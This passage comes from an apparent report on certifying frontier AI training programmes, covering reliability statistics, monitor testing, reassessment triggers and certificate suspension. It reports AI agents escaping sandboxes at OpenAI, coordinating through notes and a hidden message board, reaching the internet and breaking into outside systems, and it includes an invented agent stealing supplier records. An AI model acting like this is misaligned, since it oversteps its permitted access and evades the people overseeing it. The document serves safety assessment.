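These limits have 95% confidence, meaning that a programme with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. The probability that the programme is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what assessors knew beforehand. A certifier could accept less confidence and ask for fewer trials. At 50% confidence, about 6,900 trials without a failure would be enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000, but a programme with exactly that failure rate would pass half the time.

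The best-known use of this formula is for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it was low enough, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

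Carmakers can measure deaths per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. A certifier of AI programmes would first have to decide whether a trial is a training run, a session or a single action by an agent. The choice matters because a company could count 40 clean runs as 4 million clean actions without learning anything new.

### Why operating experience runs out

Engineers faced this problem in aviation long before self-driving cars. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that watching complex software run could not show that it met this standard.

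An observer with no prior opinion about how often a piece of software fails should, after t hours without a failure, give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, the observer should give it even odds of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

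An assessor who already thinks well of the software can draw a more confident conclusion from the same test, but most of that confidence comes from the prior opinion. In one example, an assessor sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

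Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so those that remain are rarer and harder to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testers can rule out only after another long period without failures.

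A good record of building safe systems is not enough evidence either. If a company's method has worked n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to work next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that is 11/12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure rate anyone can verify depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They were correcting later readers, who often thought the original argument set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Cheap computing had by then made much longer simulated tests possible, but with millions of simulated trials, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the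 software that marks the results can detect a failure. Both doubts apply to AI developers, who can run millions of agents in sandboxes and often use other models to grade them.

### Adding what assessors already know

Assessors usually know something about a sandbox before they test it. They may have reviewed its design or seen similar sandboxes in use. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. It then updates these probabilities with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a probability for every possible rate.

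Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose a certifier wants 95% confidence that agents escape in no more than 1 in 1,000 sessions. From reviewing the sandbox, assessors are already 90% confident that the rate is at or below 1 in 10,000. The calculation then runs as follows:

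1. Put the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the belief allows.
2. Put the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000. A sandbox that barely fails the standard is the hardest to tell from one that meets it.
3. Observe 830 clean sessions. The better sandbox would produce such a record 92% of the time, and the worse one 44% of the time.
4. Multiply each starting probability by the matching chance: 0.90 × 0.92 is about 0.828, and 0.10 × 0.44 is about 0.044.
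5. Divide 0.828 by the sum of the two results, which gives 95%.

The zero-failure formula would have required about 3,000 clean sessions. If the assessors had begun with only 10% confidence in the sandbox, they would have needed about 5,700. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, while one with 10% prior confidence would need 476 million.

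Under this method, a single escape in the example would raise the total number of sessions needed from 830 to about 7,700, assuming that no sandbox can have an escape rate below 1 in a million. The least favourable prior would then give the good sandboxes such a low escape rate that an escape would be strong evidence that the sandbox is a bad one.

However many clean sessions the company adds, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the prior belief. Assessors who can only defend a prior belief about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will never reach 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior also depends on what the certifier wants to know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives it for the probability that software will run without failure in future, a measure that may suit a fixed-term certificate.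 According to Zhao and colleagues, using the least favourable prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

For frontier AI, the hardest part is justifying the 90%. Established industries can base that figure on the histories of many similar systems. AI developers have few comparable histories, and the repeated escapes at OpenAI are a reason to start well below 90%.

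### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

All these calculations assume that the certifier fixes the number of trials in advance and looks at the result once. A continuous certifier might instead test each week's new data. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound programme would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year (1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93).

Adding each week's data to the earlier data and repeating the test on the total does not solve the problem. False alarms build up more slowly, because each test reuses the earlier data. But *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

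A company can exploit the same weakness. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing the required 30,000 trials without a failure. If it restarts the count after every failure, it has a better than even chance of a clean set within 14 attempts. The certifier therefore has to count abandoned attempts or use a method that allows for them.

### A sequential test, step by step

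Sequential tests let people check after every result. Abraham Wald published the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. A certifier could use it on the monitor in the earlier safety case, which had to catch at least 95% of planted misconduct. The test needs four inputs:

- An acceptable rate of missed misconduct, here 5%.
- An unacceptable rate, here 10%.
- The first error rate, which is the chance of failing a monitor that misses only 5%. The certifier accepts 5%.
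- The second error rate, which is the chance of passing a monitor that misses 10%. The certifier accepts 5% here too.

The certifier then keeps a running score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. Plant one piece of misconduct. If the monitor misses it, multiply the score by 2, because a bad monitor is twice as likely as a good one to miss (0.10/0.05). If the monitor catches it, multiply by about 0.947 (0.90/0.95).
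3. If the score reaches 19, stop and fail the monitor. The 19 comes from the error rates (0.95/0.05).
4. If the score falls to 1/19, stop and pass it.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A monitor passes if it catches all of the first 55 attempts and fails if it misses all of the first five. One miss cancels about 13 catches. If the monitor misses four of the first 20 attempts, its score is about 6.7 and testing continues. Two more misses in a row would then raise the score to 27, and the monitor would fail. On average, the test needs roughly 160 attempts if the monitor is good and 130 if it is bad, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates would need about 290.

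Wald's test ends with a verdict, but a certifier has to keep checking. The certifier can therefore drop step 4, let the score run indefinitely and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. If the monitor misses 5% or less, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. Zhou and colleagues describe such scores as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the system at fair odds. If the system is as good as claimed, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the first stake by 20, so a score of 20 is evidence that the system is worse.

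This version no longer guarantees that the certifier will notice a bad monitor by a given date. If the monitor misses 10% of attempts from the start, the score takes about 145 attempts to reach 20. Detection can take much longer if the monitor deteriorates later. After 300 attempts with a good monitor, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.007. If the monitor then began missing 10%, the score would need nearly 390 more attempts to reach 20. The certifier can shorten that delay by starting new scores at intervals, each with a share of the original stake, and adding them up.

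A certifier that tracks ten indicators has ten chances of a false alarm. According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), the certifier can average scores of this kind without further correction, even if the indicators are related. But if only one indicator is bad and the other scores are near zero, that one score would have to reach 200 to bring the average to 20.

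### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The tests described so far count failures that somebody has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting approach to calculate, after each session, an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester supplies a stream of realistic tasks, a way to recognise failures, a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, an acceptable chance of a new one, and an error rate. The tester can stop once the upper limit falls below the acceptable chance. With a 5% error rate, the limits hold throughout testing with at least 95% probability.

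Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which they found 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind. When they used an automated grader and checked some of its labels, the number of verified labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

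A 10% chance of a new kind of failure may be acceptable if the failure is broken code. But the method treats every kind of failure alike, so it cannot show whether the next one would be minor or catastrophic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Where an AI programme breaks the assumptions

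Trials in an AI programme are often related because agents in many sessions use the same model, sandbox and monitor, so a weakness in one session probably exists in the others. Suppose a company records 30,000 clean sessions across 30 sandbox designs. If the design alone determines whether an agent can escape, the company has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% per design rather than 1 in 10,000 per session. At OpenAI, agents also left notes for one another, so one agent's discovery made escapes by others more likely.

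Statisticians can relax the assumption that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related, but assessors still have to judge how closely related they might be. Sequential detectors also depend on assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), researchers replayed real forecasting data that broke those assumptions, and the detectors raised the alarm in all 135 runs. They recommend counting alarms on data known to be sound before relying on any guarantee. A certifier should do this before making an alarm grounds for withdrawing a certificate.

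A second problem is that evidence about one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a clean record carries over. If the company in the sandbox example changes the model after its 830 clean sessions, and assessors are certain that escapes are no more likely with the new model, no further testing is necessary. If they are 99% confident of this, the company needs about 240 more clean sessions, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 2,200. The last figure is higher than the original 830 because the assessors' strong belief was about the old model, and their belief about the new one is weaker.

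High confidence that a new model is no worse than its predecessor would be hard to defend. GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, did worse on alignment tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave by having them continue real conversations between users and earlier models. Most forecasts were reasonably close, but the rate of one kind of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. The error came mainly from differences between the simulation and real use, which a larger sample would not have corrected. Test results can mislead in a similar way if a model recognises that it is being tested.

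The third problem is that the worst harm may never have happened. Suppose five companies have each run a frontier programme for three years without a catastrophe. Those 15 programme-years rule out only yearly catastrophe rates above about 18%. The earlier example gave one route to harm a share of the risk ceiling equal to 5 in a million per year. Ruling out rates above that would take about 600,000 programme-years without a catastrophe.

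### Near misses, stress tests and structural arguments

Assessors can count near misses, and a sequential test could show that escapes from a sandbox are becoming more frequent. Near misses are much weaker evidence of how often an escape leads to catastrophe. If the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI were independent trials and none caused a catastrophe, they would rule out only a chance of catastrophe above about 3.7% per incident.

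The claim tree in the earlier safety case needed a much lower figure, 1 in 400. To show this from experience, a company would need about 1,200 unchecked escapes without severe harm, and a company with that many escapes should not be certified.

Stress tests produce evidence faster by creating dangerous situations on purpose. If skilled attackers make 3,000 independent attempts to break a sandbox and all fail, similar attackers probably succeed less than once in 1,000 tries. The test does not measure how often a model would try, or whether a stronger model would succeed. Testers can correct for choosing difficult cases only if they know how often those cases arise in ordinary use, and nobody knows how often models attempt to escape in ordinary use.

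Surviving harsh conditions is also weaker evidence for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, but software can survive a heavy attack and then fail on an unusual input in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini therefore considered stress testing more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. Zhou and colleagues point out that a targeted audit proves a system has a weakness if it finds a failure, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. Passing the audit shows that the system is sound only if the auditors' strategy would eventually have found any weakness that existed. Their guarantee also excludes weaknesses that affect less than a set share of cases, which could include a catastrophic flaw.

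Structural arguments combine evidence about separate protections, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. In the claim tree, failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for containment and 1 in 100 each for monitoring and response meant that about 1 escape attempt in 50,000 went unchecked. Showing this directly would take about 150,000 failure-free attempts. Testing each protection separately would take about 3,600 failure-free trials in total, although 95% confidence in each result gives less than 95% confidence in all three together.

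As in the claim tree, the calculation is wrong if the protections tend to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently. One reason was that some inputs were difficult for every team's program.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to avoid part of this problem. Engineers pair a complex protection with one so simple that it may have no faults, then estimate how likely the simple one is to be perfect. For example, if a sandbox fails in 1 in 1,000 attempts, and assessors are 99% sure that the network behind it has no route to the internet, the chance of an agent getting out is at most about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. The two probabilities can be multiplied because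 a perfect barrier stops every attempt, including those that defeat the sandbox. Assessors still have to justify the 99%, and a mistaken assumption could undermine their confidence in both protections. OpenAI's package service, for instance, gave agents a route to the internet that the company had not intended.

A certifier could also limit how much the safety argument relies on any one protection. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did this for safety-critical software. However good the evidence, the software's assumed chance of failing when needed could not be below 1 in 10,000. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safeguards.

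Some requirements will still be stricter than any available evidence can support. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their 2011 article that a system subject to such a requirement can be used with limited confidence in its safety, or not used at all. Society can also relax the requirement, but they thought it should do so openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than by overstating the technical evidence.

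## When to reassess, and when a certificate should lapse

A clean record cannot prove that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, so a certificate would depend heavily on conditions assessors can check, such as which models a company runs, what those models can access and who responds to alerts. Any of these can change within a day, so the certifier needs rules for when to reassess and what the company may do in the meantime.

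### Three rhythms of review

In their proposal for auditing whole companies, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They would time each review according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. They would also conduct a review after any major event, such as a release or a serious incident. Software would continuously check what changes from day to day, including whether a system's settings now differ from those the auditors saw.

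OpenAI's experience in the spring of 2026 suggests that a certifier would need all of these. A deep review of governance might have found that teams had no reliable way to combine their separate warnings. A review at the start of training on the new research models could have re-examined the sandboxes. Whatever the assessors had concluded by then, a daily check on network traffic might have detected agents on the open internet in late May, though it would probably have missed the agents' message board.

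Findings from one kind of review should also affect the timing of the others. If automated checks show that staff keep overriding alerts, for example, the certifier should bring forward the next governance review.

### Live certification

Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, auditors record the assumptions behind each finding and define in advance what counts as a material change. If a key assumption stops being true, the finding automatically loses its standing, and the certificate carries a warning or drops to a lower grade. For the invented company that trains agents to write software, the record might include these entries:

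| Recorded assumption | Automatic check | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers every training job | Compare its list with the computers' own records every hour | The missing job has a day to join the list or stop |
| The monitor catches at least 95% of planted misconduct | Plant new examples every week | Agents may run only while staff are watching |
| The company is running the version that assessors tested | Compare a digital fingerprint of the model at every launch | The certificate does not cover that model |

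Automatic consequences take effect quickly, and the company cannot negotiate them away after a bad result. But the checks have to fail safely, so if the hourly comparison stops working, the certificate should show a failed check rather than last week's success.

The hardest part is choosing the triggers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification.

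### Deciding which changes are material

For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI has committed to updating its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

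This definition rightly depends on the reasons for accepting a risk, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. One altered line in a network filter can matter more than a month of training. Its weakness is that the company judges its own reasons, and may need a full review to find out whether one is necessary. A certifier could reduce this problem by listing changes that always count, such as a new frontier model, a new connection to the internet or a replacement monitor.

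A safety argument can also weaken when the company has changed nothing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Any company that relied on the old version had a weaker containment argument once the flaw came to light, so "material change" has to include new knowledge.

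#### Trivial changes and gradual ones

A certifier that reviewed every change would soon have no time for the important ones. A security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments. Suppose a company makes 2,000 relevant changes a year, of which ten undermine its safety case. A sensitive rule for triggering reviews flags nine of those ten and 5% of the harmless changes. That produces about 109 reviews, of which only one in 12 finds a real problem. A stricter rule that flags six of the ten and 1% of the rest produces only about 26 reviews, but misses four of the ten.

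Splitting the review into two steps makes the sensitive rule practical. If every flagged change needed a three-week review, the 109 reviews would keep more than six teams busy all year. If a one-day check could first dismiss 90 of the 100 false alarms without dismissing any real problem, about a team and a half could do the work. The certifier would have to test whether the check misses real problems by fully reviewing a random sample of the dismissed changes.

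If certifiers over-react, so that every repair puts the certificate at risk, staff will also hesitate to make repairs. A company should therefore be free to install an urgent security fix immediately and tell the certifier within a day.

Gradual changes, like small updates to a safety case, can add up without any one of them triggering a reassessment. If the number of alerts per person on duty rises by 4% a month, it will never reach a trigger set at a 10% monthly rise, but after a year it will be 60% higher. The certifier should therefore also compare each measurement with its value at the last full review. A sequential test can accumulate weak evidence of decline without raising constant false alarms.

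Some decline in safety will not show up in any measurement. Experienced staff may leave, or managers may slowly become less willing to stop a run. A fixed expiry date helps because the company must make its whole case again even if nothing has triggered a reassessment.

### Annual audits and six-month reviews

Existing schemes require reassessment at fixed intervals, and some also have triggers for earlier action. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Private certification bodies audit companies against it and issue certificates that last three years. At least once each calendar year, the certifier conducts a surveillance audit, which covers part of the management system. Renewal requires a full audit.

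Between visits, the company must tell its certifier about significant changes, and the certifier can visit at short notice to follow up a change or complaint. If the company persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company has not fixed the problems by the end of the suspension, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

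These arrangements would give an AI certifier tested procedures for suspending and withdrawing certificates. But a certificate of this kind supports a much weaker conclusion than "safe enough". The one Anthropic announced in January 2025 is evidence that the company had a system for managing AI risks. It does not show that the risk from any particular training run is tolerable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a shorter cycle. In applying the code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. At least once a year, it assesses whether the framework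 behind these reports is still adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities would be risky in a certificate, because a model can stay the same while its monitor gets worse or employees connect it to more of the company's systems. OpenAI's separate trigger for new connections and serious incidents should catch some of these cases, but only if the company recognises them. Its framework also mainly covers released models, and only some of the risks from internal use.

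Neither cycle is fast enough on its own. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the agents' first note and the end of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the whole sequence could have started and ended between two six-month reviews.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has much more experience of changing its level of scrutiny between major reviews. In April 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process at all operating plants, replacing a system of periodic ratings that critics considered too subjective. The process applies to plants that already have a licence, and the NRC uses it mainly to decide how closely to watch each one and when to intervene.

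Companies report a set of indicators to the NRC every quarter. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours that the reactor runs. A rate of up to three is green, above three is white, above six is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with four shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5, which is white.

NRC inspectors provide separate evidence. Some work permanently at the plant, while specialists visit to examine subjects such as fire protection. When they find a weakness in reactor safety, they estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage and grade it by colour: green below 1 in a million, white from 1 in a million, yellow from 1 in 100,000 and red from 1 in 10,000. The red threshold equals the NRC's benchmark for the total risk of core damage. Where this calculation makes little sense, as in emergency planning, inspectors grade the finding with decision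 charts.

The NRC then combines the indicators and findings in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets its response. In simplified form:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Ordinary inspections, while the company corrects minor problems itself |
| One or two white | An extra inspection to check that the company has found and fixed the cause |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area | A broader inspection that also looks for the same cause elsewhere in the plant |
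| One red, or serious problems that are repeated or widespread | A wide inspection of the plant and its management, usually with formal commitments or orders to improve |
| Unacceptable overall | The plant may not operate, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke its licence |

The table limits bargaining because everybody knows the likely response before a problem occurs. The NRC can depart from it only with senior officials' approval. Bringing an indicator back to green is not enough to end the extra scrutiny, since that can happen by chance. Inspectors also check that the company understood the cause of the problem.

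#### How well it has worked

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first five years of results. Inspectors had recorded more than 4,000 findings and graded 97% of them green. The NRC had increased its oversight of more than three-quarters of the country's 103 plants at some point. The process could distinguish between plants and respond to problems without shutting many plants down. But these figures do not show that it prevented accidents. The decline in unplanned shutdowns after 2000 is not clear evidence of that either, because they had been falling across the industry since well before then.

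The office reviewed the subject again in 2013 and found that NRC staff in the western region had recorded more than two and a half times as many lower-level violations per reactor as staff in the south-east. The plants may have differed, but inspectors may also have applied the same rules differently.

The best-known failure came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to contain the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years while the plant's indicators stayed green. The NRC took about a year to grade the problem red, and the reactor did not restart until March 2004.

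Davis-Besse's lesson for AI is that green indicators are not proof of safety. It also shows why a decision to stop cannot wait for a final grade. The slow grade did little harm there because the plant was already shut for refuelling when workers found the hole, but a training run could continue throughout an investigation unless someone had the power to stop it first.

An AI certifier could grade an escape by counting failures among the four protections in the invented company's safety case: conduct, containment, monitoring and response. It could not copy the NRC's colour thresholds, because it has no comparable way to calculate the risk from one escape. At OpenAI on 20 September, conduct, containment and the automatic stop failed, but monitoring worked. In July monitoring failed as well, and the agents harmed an outside company. A certifier could reasonably grade the September incident yellow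 and the July one red, without claiming to know the risk from either.

### Pauses without a certifier

OpenAI suspended parts of its own programme several times in 2026, which gives some idea of what suspending a certificate would involve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company safety policies often include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. OpenAI paused because its existing safeguards were failing, which is a second kind of trigger.

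#### July and August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It used the pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring.

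When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Other research and work on customer products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

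A certifier could learn from how OpenAI handled this. OpenAI restarted work in stages, so a successful small run could inform the decision about a larger one. It also moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. Suspending all research equally could delay the repairs needed to lift the suspension.

#### The September pause

OpenAI had begun introducing network controls designed to stop one compromised job or service from giving a model unauthorised access to the internet. The model that escaped on 20 September got out through a single weakness in the filtering of internet address lookups. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) explains that the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used the weakness to ask an outside chatbot. The chatbot could not identify the person. The harm was minor, but the escape was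 strong evidence that OpenAI had not yet achieved the protection it had described in August.

This time OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October.

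Before restarting, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which could have stopped the September access. It also had teams of agents try to break out, guided by code and hints from researchers. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI reported that it had fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

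Finding so many weaknesses shows that the tests were demanding. But the company concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Agents might still be able to escape by a difficult route without being detected, or by an easy one that the monitors would detect. For a certificate, the company would have to say how hard an escape needed to be and how quickly staff would stop one.

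OpenAI itself decided that the protections were good enough to restart training. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research's earlier review covered the monitoring only as it stood on or before 21 July, and that they had not verified the later repairs. So no outside body appears to have checked the most important evidence before training resumed, although OpenAI may have taken advice it has not disclosed.

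The pauses still count in OpenAI's favour, because they delayed valuable work and, on 20 September, the company stopped before anyone had suffered serious harm. But the executives who decided when work could resume were also the ones who lost out from the delay, which is a problem for outsiders relying on their judgement. Even an honest executive in that position may become too ready to accept the latest repair.

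#### Limits short of a pause

Some dangers call for limiting what models can do while their development continues. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites, without access to the open internet. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced this change. Either policy would correspond to a restriction on a certificate.

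Such limits can be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He questioned whether one company acting alone would gain enough safety to justify this. Under OpenAI's policy, research systems keep the network connections they need to operate.

### Five states for a certificate

No organisation has yet defined the possible states of a certificate for a frontier AI programme. The scheme below combines ideas from the nuclear table, the ISO rules, live certification and the 2026 pauses. Its time limits are illustrative.

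- **Valid:** the company may carry out all the work that the certificate describes.
- **Under review:** existing work continues, but the company may not expand the part that has changed.
- **Restricted:** the company must stop named activities or carry them out with extra safeguards.
- **Suspended:** frontier training and internal use stop, except for approved work on repairs and safety.
- **Withdrawn:** the company has no certificate and must apply again from the beginning.

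| Move to | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Evidence for reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under review | A material change, near miss or failed automatic check | Software or the certifier's duty officer | At once, then up to 30 days for the review | An updated safety case and tests of the changed system |
| Restricted | A safety claim has lost its support, but other protections still work | The lead assessor | Decision within 2 days, then up to 90 days for repairs | New tests by people who did not make the repairs |
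| Suspended | Severe harm, several protections failing together, or a dangerous activity that the company cannot show it has stopped | The duty officer, then a panel | At once, with a panel decision within 3 days, then up to 6 months for repairs | A known cause, independently tested repairs, a successful surprise drill and a staged restart |
| Withdrawn | Concealment, forbidden work during a suspension, or no adequate repair in 6 months | The certifier's board | Decision within 30 days | A new application and a full assessment |

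If a review or repair runs past its deadline, the certificate should move to the next stricter state. Otherwise, a company could keep a valid certificate by answering questions slowly. This follows the same logic as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts, which requires a pause when doubt is unresolved. If the assessors miss their own deadline, a second team should take over instead, and the certifier should publish the reason for the delay.

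Quick decisions will sometimes be wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. For a suspension, the company should be able to make those corrections before the panel meets, but work should remain stopped while it does.

The certificate's states would also need legal or commercial consequences. Without them, a company in a voluntary scheme could lose its certificate and carry on as before. Public products need separate treatment, because suddenly switching off a model that hospitals or businesses rely on could cause harm. The certifier could let an unaffected product continue while barring new releases and risky internal work.

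### An invented year

Suppose the company that trains software-writing agents receives a one-year certificate in January. The certificate covers five training runs and the internal use of one finished model.

In March the company finishes a new model that can work unattended for a whole weekend, whereas the old one usually stopped after an hour. The company reports this as a material change, and the certificate's status changes to "under review". Existing work continues, but employees may not yet give the new model access to internal systems. The company wants to reuse its break-out tests from January, but the assessors refuse because the attackers in those tests included the old model, which stopped sooner. The new model spends two weeks trying to escape and fails. After 24 days the certificate is valid again, with a rule that somebody must be on duty whenever the new model works unattended.

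In June the company replaces its monitor with one that costs half as much to run and reports the replacement as a minor change. The next automatic check plants 60 examples of misconduct, and the new monitor misses seven. A monitor that met the 95% standard would miss at least that many only about 3% of the time. Within a day, the lead assessor restricts the certificate so that agents may run only while staff are watching. The company could appeal and argue that 60 examples are too few, but it decides that returning to the old monitor for unattended work would be quicker. An outside team confirms that the old monitor still meets the standard, and the restriction ends after 12 days.

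In August an agent finds a way out of its sandbox through a shared file-storage service. A second barrier stops it from reaching the internet. The company reports the near miss that afternoon, and the certificate's status changes to "under review". Investigators find that three other training runs use the same service. The assessors restrict all four runs until the company removes the service, which takes 16 days. They don't restrict the fifth run, because it never had access to the service.

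In October an agent uses an approved search tool to break into a supplier's database and copies customer records. The monitor raises an alert after 20 minutes, and staff stop that agent but let the other runs that have the tool continue for another four hours. The duty officer suspends the certificate the same evening. The company then shows that two of its five runs never had the tool. Two days later, the panel confirms the suspension for the three runs that had it and lets the other two continue under restrictions.

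The company finds the cause quickly and, after three weeks, says it is ready to restart. Outside testers then discover a second route through the same tool, so the suspension continues. By the seventh week the repairs have passed testing, and staff complete a surprise shutdown drill in nine minutes. The company restarts its smallest suspended run first, with the tool disabled. After two weeks without new problems, the panel allows the other runs to resume, still under restrictions.

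The January renewal is the assessors' hardest decision of the year. Each repair worked, and the company correctly reported every event except the change of monitor. But in both August and October its agents used a permitted service in a way the company had not foreseen. Fixing those two services does not show that the company can recognise the next service that could be used in an unforeseen way. The assessors therefore renew the certificate for six months instead of another full year, keep the search tool disabled, and require an outside team to map every service the agents can reach before the company may ask for the restrictions to end.

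## What assessors need to see inside a company

The assessors in the invented year could catch the failing monitor and trace the faulty storage service only because the company let them plant tests in its systems and see which services each run used. Assessors with only a finished model and written policies would have had to take the company's word on both points.

Brundage and colleagues based their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how much an auditor has to take on trust. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's findings, even if those findings are that a company's safeguards are dreadful.

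### The four levels

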